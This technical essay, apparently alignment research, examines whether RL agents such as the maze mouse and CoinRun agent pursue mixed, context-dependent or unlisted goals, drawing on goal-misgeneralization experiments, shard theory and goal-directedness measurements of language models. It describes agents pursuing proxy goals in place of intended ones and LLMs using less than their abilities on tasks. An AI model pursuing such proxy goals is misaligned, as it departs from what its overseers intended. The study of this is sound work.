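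The essay distinguishes two kinds of motivation that affect behavior only in some situations. A *sparse* motivation is always present but has a target that only some situations contain. For example, a mouse might always like cheese but act on this only in mazes that have some. A *context-dependent* motivation is itself present only in some situations, such as a liking for cheese that disappears when the cheese is far from the corner. Either kind needs to correlate with reward only in the narrow set of situations where it affects behavior, so many more motivations can survive training than if each had to correlate with reward everywhere.

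In the maze, a mouse that heads for the top right and then switches to the cheese gets as much reward in training as one that always heads for the cheese, so reward alone doesn't determine which of the two training produces. The essay lists other considerations on both sides. One general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent, while special-purpose habits may be faster to compute.

It also gives a reason to expect training to favor a general motivation over a collection of narrow ones. Each time training introduces a new kind of situation, a general motivation that already works there gets stronger, while the collection needs another narrow motivation added. The exception is training with only a few kinds of incentive, where a few narrow motivations are enough. The maze agent's training was an extreme case of this, with one kind of reward in one part of the maze.

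None of this requires separate parts inside the network. The essay uses motivations to predict what an AI does, and explicitly does not claim that the AI contains anything shaped like a motivation. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, by contrast, makes a claim about circuits. A single tangled network might behave exactly as though several tendencies were competing, so evidence from its activations could refute the claim about circuits without refuting the claim about behavior.

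Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario project, distinguishes two ways to combine motives, weighted compromises and if-else compromises. With a weighted compromise, the agent always cares about both goals and trades one off against the other. With an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal when some condition holds and the other when it doesn't, so it passes up easy chances to serve both at once. Kokotajlo's example is a person who belongs to an activist group and has an ordinary job, and who never notices at work that the company could help the cause with almost no effort.

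The mouse often leaves the path to the corner for cheese outside the top-right region, so Kokotajlo's if-else rule (go to the top-right region, and once there, go to the cheese) is too simple. A weighted compromise with fixed weights doesn't fit either, because it would make the mouse accept shorter detours before longer ones, and the mouse took a four-square detour in one maze but skipped a two-square detour in another. The additive model can account for both choices because the strengths of its tendencies vary. If the strength of the cheese tendency falls gradually with distance, the model behaves like a weighted compromise with shifting weights. If it drops suddenly at some boundary, the model becomes an if-else rule. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by moving the cheese one square at a time and checking whether the probability of each choice at the fork changes gradually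 or suddenly.

Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in a true account of the goals of Agent-3, the fictional advanced AI in the scenario, and a 40 percent chance that weighted compromises would. Two colleagues rated the two kinds equally likely, one giving each kind 90 percent and the other 80 percent. These are guesses about a hypothetical system, but they show that people who expect mixed goals can disagree about the kind of mixture.

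### Whether the view could be wrong

Without restrictions on its scores, this model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. A single tendency whose score is $\log \pi(a\mid x)$ reproduces the policy exactly. Adding up scores and turning them into probabilities therefore provides no information about the agent until someone restricts what the scores can be.

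Critics of shard theory made a similar complaint. They said it lacked a precise definition of a shard, a procedure for finding the shards in a given agent, and an account of how much weight each shard has and how their influences combine. One critic argued that the theory was hardly a hypothesis and mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb.

Turner conceded that the theory couldn't yet make precise predictions, but denied that it was compatible with any behavior. Shards should be active in situations like those in which reward strengthened them. In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory can explain this by a long history of reward for deferring to such figures, but it couldn't explain people becoming equally obedient around chihuahuas. Another defense was that the theory is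 best tested through its assumptions, such as that the brain learns by reinforcement. This defense doesn't help with the maze agent, because the dispute is about what the agent learned from reinforcement, not whether it learned that way.

Turner's reply is better, because it ties each tendency to a training history that outsiders can inspect. Evidence could also count against the theory, for example if the mouse were drawn to the bottom-left corner or were most eager for cheese in the places least like its training. The team instead observed that cheese attracted the mouse most strongly near the corner where it had been during training.

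But the constraint is loose. A fork far from the top-right region should weaken the cheese tendency, but it might also weaken the corner tendency, so either sign of that coefficient would have been compatible with competing tendencies. The places where the mouse stopped short of the corner raise the same problem, because attributing each one to another shard explains nothing unless we can tell from the training history which shard to expect.

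The theory is similarly compatible with different outcomes over time. A participant in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* recalls objecting that a more goal-directed shard would eventually take control from the others, then finding that this was already one of the theory's claims. Without an account of when the takeover happens, both a lasting mixture and a single dominant goal can count as confirmation. Overall, the participant thought the theory "isn't wrong but it's incomplete in some really important ways".

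An experiment could disprove a stricter version of this view, in which the cheese tendency's score depends only on where the cheese is relative to the mouse and the corner, and the corner tendency's score doesn't depend on the cheese. An experimenter could then measure the corner tendency by taking the cheese out of a maze. In the worked example, the far cheese raises the probability of going right from 12 to 18 percent, which corresponds to adding 0.5 to the score. In another maze where the corner's pull at the fork is only 1, cheese in the same relative position should also add 0.5, raising the probability from 27 to 38 percent. If the change in score were 0.5 in one maze, 3 in the next and negative in a third, the choices would still depend on the layout, but two independent pulls would not explain them.

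## The view that the agent has one goal nobody listed

An agent whose choices depend on the layout may be following a single goal that the experimenters never considered, rather than several goals at once. Experimenters usually describe candidate goals in human terms, such as "go to yellow things" or "go to lines", but a network may respond to a visual feature that people don't notice or have no word for. If it follows that feature consistently, its choices will fit one candidate goal in some tests and another in others, so it will seem inconsistent to anyone who scores it against the listed goals.

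A formal method of scoring doesn't avoid the problem. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for inferring an agent's goal from its behavior:

$$P(R\mid\tau)\propto P(\tau\mid R)\,P(R).$$

Here $P(R)$ is the probability of goal $R$ before the test, and $P(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as this one did. The probabilities of the listed goals after the test add up to 1, so an unlisted goal gets no probability, whatever the agent does.

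Suppose the list contains two goals, and an agent with either goal makes the matching choice 90 percent of the time. The agent under test makes 20 choices that match only the first goal and 20 that match only the second. This record has the same probability under both goals, $0.9^{20}\times0.1^{20}$, so they stay at even odds and the agent appears to have a mixture of the two. An unlisted goal that matches all 40 choices would make the record $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, times more probable. If that goal were added to the list, it would end up far more probable than either of the others, even with a starting probability of one in a million.

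### The yellow gem and the red line

The best-studied example concerns color and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, placed randomly so that its position couldn't serve as a proxy. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to prefer color over shape.

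When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result, they noticed that the agent often couldn't see both objects. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64×64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, each square is then two or three pixels wide, so a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem about 20 percent.

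To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the two objects vanish independently and an agent that can't see either one is equally likely to reach each first.

| Agent | Both visible (40% of mazes) | Only the gem visible (40%) | Only the line visible (10%) | Neither visible (10%) | Gem overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference | Gem half the time | Gem | Line | Gem half the time | 65% |
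| Prefers yellow to red | Gem | Gem | Line | Gem half the time | 85% |
| Can't detect red lines at all | Gem | Gem | Gem half the time | Gem half the time | 90% |

With 102 trials, the observed 89 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points. That rules out the agent with no preference but can't distinguish between the other two. The agent could have appeared to prefer yellow only because it couldn't detect red lines.

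### Following one color channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test to remove these problems. They used only 5×5 mazes, redrew the objects in pure colors, and removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. To allow for accidental contact, they counted 80 percent as a full preference.

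Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which matched the original result. But when the team replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. A green line is no more yellow than a red one, so a general preference for yellow can't explain the change.

The proposed explanation depends on how the agent receives images. The network gets three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent could therefore learn to find the yellow line using only the red channel or only the green channel, and nothing in training favored either. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel, and a green line is invisible in the red channel.

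The table below compares the two original candidates with two agents that look for lines in a single channel and go to the gem when they can see nothing else.

| Objects offered | "Go to yellow" | "Go to lines" | Lines in the green channel | Lines in the red channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Gem | Line | Gem | Line |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem | Line | Line | Gem |
| Red line, green line | Either | Either | Green line | Red line |

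The agent that uses the green channel would seem to choose by color in the first test and by shape in the second, even though its rule stays the same. It also responds to shape more than the original result suggested. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so brightness in that channel can't explain a preference for the line.

The first 100 agents didn't fit this table perfectly. If agents that preferred the gem to the green line were using the red channel, they should also have preferred the red line to the gem, but few agents did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, whose brightness is unevenly distributed among the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were then much more similar. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many of these agents preferred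 red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

The team also checked whether the same agents behaved as expected in different tests. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the two preferences tended to go together. In a regression, one accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the other ($R^2 = 0.56$).

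### What the channels don't explain

Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected a stronger relationship. Chance in the test levels can't account for much of the remaining 44 percent, since a preference measured over 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Fitting a straight line may account for some of it, because the channel explanation doesn't require the two preferences to rise in proportion. But the channel explanation clearly doesn't fit some agents. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The team suggests it may have learned the line's shape and also acquired a weaker preference for green.

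The competent agents with no overall preference between the red line and the gem may have detected objects in both channels. They may also have gone to whichever object was nearer, which would be another single goal that nobody listed. Sorting the 1,000 test levels by which object was closer would show whether they did.

The explanation was weakest for 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. That line appears only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, so the team expected these agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem. About half went for the gem instead, and the team could not explain this. In other tests, some of these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they perceived them as walls. If so, they might also have avoided the yellow line because it contains green.

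A few agents behaved even more strangely. Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, two seemed to ignore the blue channel, which the explanation would allow. Another strongly favored purple lines but did worse than random movement when choosing between two lines that were each pure red, green or blue. One agent trained on a red line capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was green, even though red and blue share no channel.

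The outcome varies with the random seed, so each agent may have its own hidden goal. Whether the color channel is part of that goal also depends partly on how we describe the agent. In these tests, an agent that wants lines but can't see red ones behaves just like an agent that wants lines in the green channel.

### Through the wall in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it and kept moving right every time, so its true chance of stopping there is probably below 3 percent.

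This rules out the goal of getting to the wall and staying there. A goal of touching the wall once is harder to rule out, because it doesn't specify what the agent does afterwards. During training the episode ended at the coin, beside the wall, so the agent never learned what to do next. But a goal of touching the wall wouldn't explain why the agent always continued to the right, while a goal of moving right would. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent has a goal of reaching some place on the far right or just a habit of moving right.

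The network's estimate of future reward suggested a different goal. Within an episode, it typically peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually stood in training. Langosco and colleagues also compared the estimate across 950 images from different stages of the game. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from this estimate would have concluded that it wanted to reach the wall, and would have expected it to stop there.

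The mismatch is possible because proximal policy optimization trains an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation. Training compares the results of each action with that estimate. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic, so the two can be mismatched without changing what the agent does.

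The actor and the critic also have different things to learn. With the discount factor of 0.999 used here, a 10-point coin is worth about 7.4 points from 300 steps away and 9.9 points from 10 steps away. To estimate these values, the critic has to detect how close the agent is to the end of the level, and the wall is a good sign that the end is near. The actor only has to choose a move, and moving right is usually correct at both distances.

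Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that the actor and critic need different information. They gave each its own network and trained both with the same algorithm on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network held 23 percent more information about which action the agent had taken between two observations and 20 percent less about which training level the agent was in. The critic's network held 48 percent less information about the action and 35 percent more about the level.

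The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their network, so these figures don't apply to it directly. Still, the figures make it less surprising that the actor and critic followed different proxies. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right things.

### How to test an unlisted goal

Both experiments started with a feature that the candidate goals shared. A yellow gem resembles a yellow line in both the red and green channels, and replacing the red line with a green one showed that the channels mattered separately. In CoinRun, moving right and reaching the wall coincided until the wall became permeable. Once such a change suggests a new goal, the experimenter should use that goal to predict the agent's choices in new cases, preferably ones where the old candidates would lead to different choices, and then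 test those predictions.

This method differs from fitting a goal afterwards because it checks the goal against new cases. With enough possible features to choose from, an experimenter can explain almost any set of choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two targets at random in 10 mazes, and the experimenter compares its choices with 200 unrelated yes-or-no features of the mazes. Each feature has about a 2 percent chance of matching at least 9 of the 10 choices, in one direction or the other, so the chance that at least one feature does is about 99 percent. But in 20 new mazes, that feature will match about 10 choices on average, and it has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching 18 or more.

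Ramanauskas and Şimşek developed the channel explanation on their first 100 agents, and it correctly predicted a relationship between preferences in 100 new ones. It then made the wrong prediction for agents trained on a red line, so it is a partial explanation, but it has more support than a goal that no one has tested on new cases.

Brown and Young applied the same idea on a larger scale. They trained some agents to reach one object and then retrained them to reach another. The agents often kept their preferences for features of the first object. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, along with crosses. Someone who knew only about the second stage might have listed "red" and "cross" as the candidate goals and seen the agent's choices of blue diamonds as mistakes.

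They then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It simulates how training changes the agent's preference for each color and shape, and lets training on one feature affect the preference for another. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the choices of agents with two stages, with about half the average error of a model that gave every outcome the same probability. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse. Because the model had not been fitted to any agents with two stages, these predictions are better evidence than a close fit to choices already observed.

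In Brown and Young's agents, shape usually influenced choices more than color did. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because their mazes, objects and network were different, but it suggests that favoring color over shape isn't a general tendency of such agents.

### Recent cases of hidden features

Other recent work has found agents relying on features that their tasks don't make obvious. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning chose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt instead of whether the task required them. The effect grew with the correlation between cue and task in training, and largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80 percent. Such an agent's tool use would seem erratic to anyone who hadn't tested the effect of varying the cue.

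However, a feature that experimenters overlooked may be the agent's source of information rather than its goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that plays the video game Pong and estimates the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle. A modified version of the game separates the two by keeping the opponent still whenever the ball approaches the agent. An agent that missed the ball in this version might still be trying to hit it, but relying on the paddle to locate it.

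Research on image classifiers shows how hard it can be to establish that a hidden feature is responsible for a model's behavior. In a well-known test, researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks usually followed the texture, suggesting that they relied more on texture than shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the test allowed only two answers and that its textures also contained pieces of outlines. They instead disrupted one feature at a time. A standard network kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut the pictures into small patches and shuffled them. They concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts.

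Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenge that conclusion in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that shuffling patches may remove more useful information than smoothing does. When they compared disruptions that made the categories about equally hard to distinguish, all five of their convolutional networks relied more on texture. But they also distorted the pictures smoothly instead of shuffling patches. Smooth distortion may leave local outlines more intact, so the two studies may not have tested the same kind of shape. Tests of agents can also involve unequal disruptions. If removing one feature changes an agent's choices more than removing another, the first removal may just have been more drastic.

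A hidden feature may also determine which of several goals an agent pursues without being a goal itself. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no apparent reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. An experimenter could test this by moving the suspected feature. If the feature is the goal, the agent should go to its new location, but if it only determines which goal the agent pursues, the agent should still go to one of the familiar targets, though perhaps a different one.

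For the maze agent, a single unlisted goal (perhaps one that assigns value to both the cheese and places near the corner) would have to predict which cheese the mouse skips and where it stops when it doesn't reach the corner. If someone noticed that the mouse often stops at the end of a long corridor, they could generate new mazes where the longest corridor leads away from the corner, remove the cheese, and, before running the mouse, write down where it should stop.

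## The view that the test or the agent's competence is at fault

A test that specifies in advance where the mouse should stop is fair only if the mouse can get there. A mouse that rarely reaches distant cheese might be pursuing it and failing. If a mouse reaches two targets equally often, the way the experimenter scores trials might explain the result. Either problem could produce mixed results in an agent with one ordinary goal.

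### Whether the agent could have reached the target

Most of the maze agent's journeys in training led up and to the right overall, though winding corridors sometimes took it down or left for a few squares. One respondent to the maze team's questionnaire predicted that the agent's performance would decline faster with distance when the cheese was below it or to its left.

That prediction fits the maze in which the mouse is three squares above the cheese but heads for the top-right corner. This looks like a preference for the corner, but the mouse also had little practice moving down, toward the cheese.

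Maze-solving networks can fail after small changes even when there is no second target. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested two networks that receive a picture of a maze and draw the path from a marked start to a marked end. Earlier researchers had trained both on 9×9 mazes whose start square had exactly one open neighbor. One network solved all 100 test mazes of size 99×99, but its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent when the start square could have several open neighbors. The other network did worse on the largest mazes, but its accuracy fell only to 94 percent when the start squares changed, so a network's performance under one kind of change is a poor guide to its performance under another.

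Knutson and colleagues describe their results as goal misgeneralization. One network seems to have learned to fill in dead ends instead of finding the shortest path, which would explain why it fails in mazes with loops. But filling in dead ends still works when the start has several neighbors, so failures in those mazes look more like incompetence.

The obvious control is to offer one target at a time. If the mouse reliably reaches cheese in the lower right when nothing else attracts it, inability can't explain why it ignores the same cheese when the top-right corner also attracts it. With a line and a gem, the experimenter can remove one of them. The mouse is harder to test because every maze has a top-right corner. A wall across the route to the corner would leave the cheese as the only reachable target, but the mouse might still head for the corner and stop at the wall.

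Testing the corner alone is easier. An experimenter could remove the cheese and choose mazes where the route to the corner runs down or left for a long stretch. If the mouse gets through those stretches, it isn't generally bad at moving in those directions.

### Measuring pursuit relative to ability

Single-target tests can also correct a score for limited ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

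$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the return of the agent's policy, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the return of a random policy, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same relevant capabilities as the agent. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the experimenter has underestimated the agent's capabilities.

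Suppose the trained mouse reaches cheese in the bottom right in 30 percent of mazes when the corner is a competing target and in 40 percent when the cheese is the only target. A mouse that moves at random reaches it in 5 percent, so the trained mouse gains 25 points over chance when the corner competes. That is 0.26 of the 95 points a perfect mouse would gain, but 0.71 of the 35 points the trained mouse gains when the cheese is the only target, so most of what looked like indifference to the cheese was lack of skill.

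In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied the formula to eight language models, which far stronger models have since replaced. The models stacked simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

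Repeated measurements greatly reduce errors in this task. With blocks of 8 and 8.5 centimeters, a model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about a third of the time. If it averages 16 measurements of each, the error rate falls to about 4 percent.

To estimate ability, the researchers gave the models the simpler task of finding one block's height and recorded their errors. They then simulated the towers that a model with errors of that size should be able to build. Most models built worse towers than the simulated ones. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The extra length of the larger task didn't explain the drop in performance. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

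A task that combined planning with building shows why the correction matters. No model did it perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was its only task but did no better than the others on the full task, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

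The method assumes that an agent tries harder on the small task than on the large one, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious problem for the maze agent, because a mouse that cares little about distant cheese may ignore it even when the cheese is the only target. If the mouse reached the cheese in 30 percent of mazes in both tests, it would score a perfect 1, and the experimenter would mistake its indifference for incompetence. The score also covers only the goal the experimenter specifies, so a low score doesn't show what else the agent pursues.

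### Comparing three returns

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler check. They measured each trained agent's intended return in levels where the goals agree, and both its intended return and its proxy return in levels where the goals differ. They used the proxy reward only to score the agents after training.

| Intended return, goals agree | Intended return, goals differ | Proxy return, goals differ | Likely explanation |
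|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | The agent pursues the proxy goal |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent is generally incompetent |
| High | Low | Low | The agent can't cope with the new levels, or has an unlisted goal |
| High | Middling | Middling | The result is mixed |

In the two cheese games, all agents did well where the intended and proxy goals agreed, and the proxy return was high where the intended return was low. General incompetence therefore doesn't explain why some of them missed the cheese.

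The proxy goal is harder to define in their version of keys and chests, so they recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. The test levels had only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many. The check also showed a gap in competence, as agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did poorly on levels with few keys and many chests.

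The cheese is out of reach in some test levels, so these returns have to be compared with a realistic maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated that maximum from the return of agents trained only on the second kind of level, where the goals usually differ.

The check is least informative about mixed results, because it averages over 256 levels. One agent might go to the cheese in half the levels and to the corner in the other half. Another might visit the corner and then the cheese in half the levels and get lost in the rest. Both would have intermediate intended and proxy returns. Recording the order of visits in each level would distinguish the two agents.

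### Long paths and one-sided endings

A mouse can also appear to prefer nearby cheese because longer paths offer more chances for error. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.97 and any wrong step ends the attempt. The mouse then has a $0.97^5$, or 86 percent, chance of reaching cheese 5 steps away and a $0.97^{30}$, or 40 percent, chance of reaching cheese 30 steps away. It pursues both equally, but judged by successes alone, it would seem to lose interest as the cheese gets farther away. The real maze agent can usually turn around after a wrong step, so distance should reduce its success rate less.

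Scoring only the first move at the decision square avoids this problem, because one move is counted however far away the cheese is. The maze team did this for its hand-edited mazes but not for its regressions. It suspected that scoring moves around the decision square would have shown the effect of straight-line distance more clearly, but doing so would have taken considerable extra work.

In other experiments, Mini and colleagues corrected for path length by taking the geometric mean of the step probabilities, $(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}$. If every step has probability 0.97, the result is 0.97 for a path of any length.

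This correction has the opposite bias when the mouse's reluctance is concentrated at one fork. Suppose the mouse turns toward the cheese with probability 0.1 and takes every other step correctly with probability 0.97. The geometric mean is 0.62 for a 5-step path and 0.90 for a 30-step path, because the longer path averages the fork with more easy steps. The mouse would seem more willing to go to the distant cheese, even though it is equally likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork in both cases.

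The way episodes end creates a different bias. In the maze agent's environment, an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese but not when it reaches the corner, so the mouse can visit the corner and then the cheese, but not the other way around.

Suppose the mouse chooses the cheese with probability 0.4 and the corner with probability 0.6 each time it is at the fork. If it has time to return from the corner three times, it makes up to four choices and reaches the cheese with probability $1-0.6^4$, or 87 percent. An experimenter who counted final outcomes would conclude that the mouse strongly prefers cheese, although it chooses the corner more often. This bias in the count disappears if the mouse always stays in the corner once it gets there.

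This could also inflate the strongest effect in the maze regressions, that of the distance between the cheese and the top-right corner. A mouse wandering around that corner is more likely to come across cheese nearby than cheese across the maze. The hand-edited mazes suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since the team judged those by the mouse's first move.

Recording which target the mouse reaches first removes the bias. Ending the episode at either target also works. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this in a game where the mouse chooses between cheese and a dish. However, each target can then block the way to the other, so the experimenter must leave out levels where the only path to the cheese crosses the dish.

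### Trials that end at neither target

Some trials end at neither target, and how an experimenter counts them can change the result. In a hypothetical example, an agent runs 100 trials with the cheese nearby and 100 with it far away.

| | Cheese nearby | Cheese far away |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the cheese | 80 | 20 |
| Reached the corner | 20 | 20 |
| Reached neither | 0 | 60 |
| Cheese, as a share of trials that reached a target | 80% | 50% |

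The mouse reaches the corner equally often whether the cheese is near or far away, but when the cheese is far away it usually reaches neither. Leaving out these "neither" trials makes the corner look more attractive when the cheese is far away. Counting them as corner trials would make the apparent change even larger, from 20 to 80 percent.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test using images in which the shape matches one category and the texture matches another. Networks and people classified each image into one of 16 categories, but the researchers calculated preferences only from answers that matched the shape or the texture. Among those answers, a standard network chose texture 77.9 percent of the time and people chose shape 95.9 percent of the time.

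Geirhos and colleagues used small side charts to plot the share of answers that matched either feature, and noted that many images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. They told people to guess if unsure, so someone who recognized nothing still had to pick a category.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that identifies the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80 and 20 percent. When they let convolutional networks use all their labels, on average 4 percent of the answers matched the shape and 21 percent matched the texture. About three quarters matched neither, and the score leaves those answers out.

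Restricting the networks to a limited set of labels raised the figures to 20 percent for shape and 30 percent for texture. If "rabbit" isn't allowed, a network whose first choice is "rabbit" has to use its second choice, which may happen to match the image's shape or texture. The usual score, computed from these averages, would rise from 16 to 40 percent shape, even though the networks and images are the same.

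Geirhos and colleagues ran a version of the single-target control by using only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognized separately. But combining two recognizable features can make one of them unrecognizable. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a clock texture hides the shape of a bear. An agent might likewise be able to find either of two objects when it appears alone but fail to detect one when both are present.

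Burgert and colleagues add that the result of a forced choice can reflect how noticeable a feature is rather than how much a network relies on it. In the original test, the texture covered the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports this criticism. It reports that a standard network's preference for texture grew linearly as the background went from plain white to the original texture. The people in the original test may also have been biased, because they answered by clicking icons that showed the objects' outlines.

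In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with category names and gave people a "not clear" button. They counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability was above 0.5. When they shuffled small patches of the image, people kept 76 percent of their accuracy, far more than the standard network did. The shuffling test avoids forcing a choice between two features, but it also creates artificial edges between patches, which could reduce accuracy independently of the missing shape.

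### How much of this applies to the maze agent

The maze studies rule out the simplest version of the competence explanation. The agent almost always got the cheese in training, and Mini and colleagues reject the idea that it just needed more training. It also finds its way through large, unfamiliar mazes to the top right, so it hasn't lost its general ability to navigate. It sometimes skips cheese that is only a two-square detour away, which is hard to explain by the length of the path.

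Mini and colleagues also argue that the agent must have context-dependent goals because distances in the maze, such as the one between the cheese and the corner, predict whether it reaches the cheese. But these distances would also predict its failures if it were bad at finding routes to cheese far from the corner. The distances are also correlated with each other, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate.

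The hand-edited mazes are better evidence, but a mouse must work out where a corridor leads before it can choose the right one. If the network can't trace a long path through the picture, lengthening the path to the cheese will make the correct first move less likely, even if the mouse's goal of reaching the cheese is just as strong.

The regressions also group together all trials in which the mouse misses the cheese, whether it reached the corner or stopped somewhere else. This may not change the results much, since the mouse apparently rarely gets stuck in unexpected places. Counting the two outcomes separately at each distance would show whether the mouse stops somewhere else more often when the cheese is far away.

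Even a real gap in competence wouldn't rule out competing tendencies, because the agent may be better at reaching one target than another. Training improves whatever skills the agent uses to earn reward, so a mouse could learn to find long routes to the corner but only short ones to cheese. Its behavior would fit either an inability to find distant cheese or a cheese-seeking tendency that weakens with distance.

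Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if a little further tuning is enough for it to succeed. One way to test for competence by this criterion is to train the agent briefly on distant cheese and see whether it improves much faster than an untrained network. But this training would also reward the agent for going to cheese, so it could strengthen that tendency as well as reveal an existing skill.

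A test without further training could use corridors of the same length and direction. In some mazes the corridor would lead to the top-right corner, with no cheese in the maze, and in others it would lead to cheese. If the mouse failed in both, the corridor would be the likely problem. If the mouse followed the corridor only when it led to the corner, a general inability to travel that far or in that direction could not explain why it missed the cheese.

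## Whether one fixed goal could produce the same choices

An agent that always wants the same things can still choose differently when distances change. If a mouse goes to the cheese when it is near but to the corner when the cheese is far away but reachable, its goal may be the same in both cases, even if it seems to change. We can test for a single goal by checking whether one utility function, a rule that assigns fixed values to outcomes, accounts for the choices in every maze.

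### Trading value against distance

Suppose the mouse values the cheese at $V_c$ and the corner at $V_k$, expects to get only one of them, and discounts delay by a factor $\gamma$ per step. At the decision square, the cheese is $d_c$ steps away and the corner is $d_k$ steps away. The mouse should go for the cheese if

$$V_c\,\gamma^{d_c} > V_k\,\gamma^{d_k}.$$

Taking logarithms and collecting the distances on one side gives $(d_c-d_k)(-\ln\gamma) < \ln(V_c/V_k)$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $-\ln\gamma$ is positive, and we can divide by it:

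$$d_c-d_k < \frac{\ln(V_c/V_k)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

The mouse takes the cheese as long as the extra distance, compared with going to the corner, stays below a fixed threshold. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the cheese is worth twice as much as the corner, the threshold is 0.693/0.0513, or about 13.5 steps. With the corner 20 steps away, the mouse goes for cheese at 33 steps but not at 34. An experimenter would see it choose the cheese when the cheese is near and the corner when the cheese is far, although the mouse's values never change.

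Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example. Their agent always takes the shortest path to a square x in one maze, so x seems to be the only thing it wants. But the agent has also valued another square, y, all along, though less than x. When they move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent goes to y.

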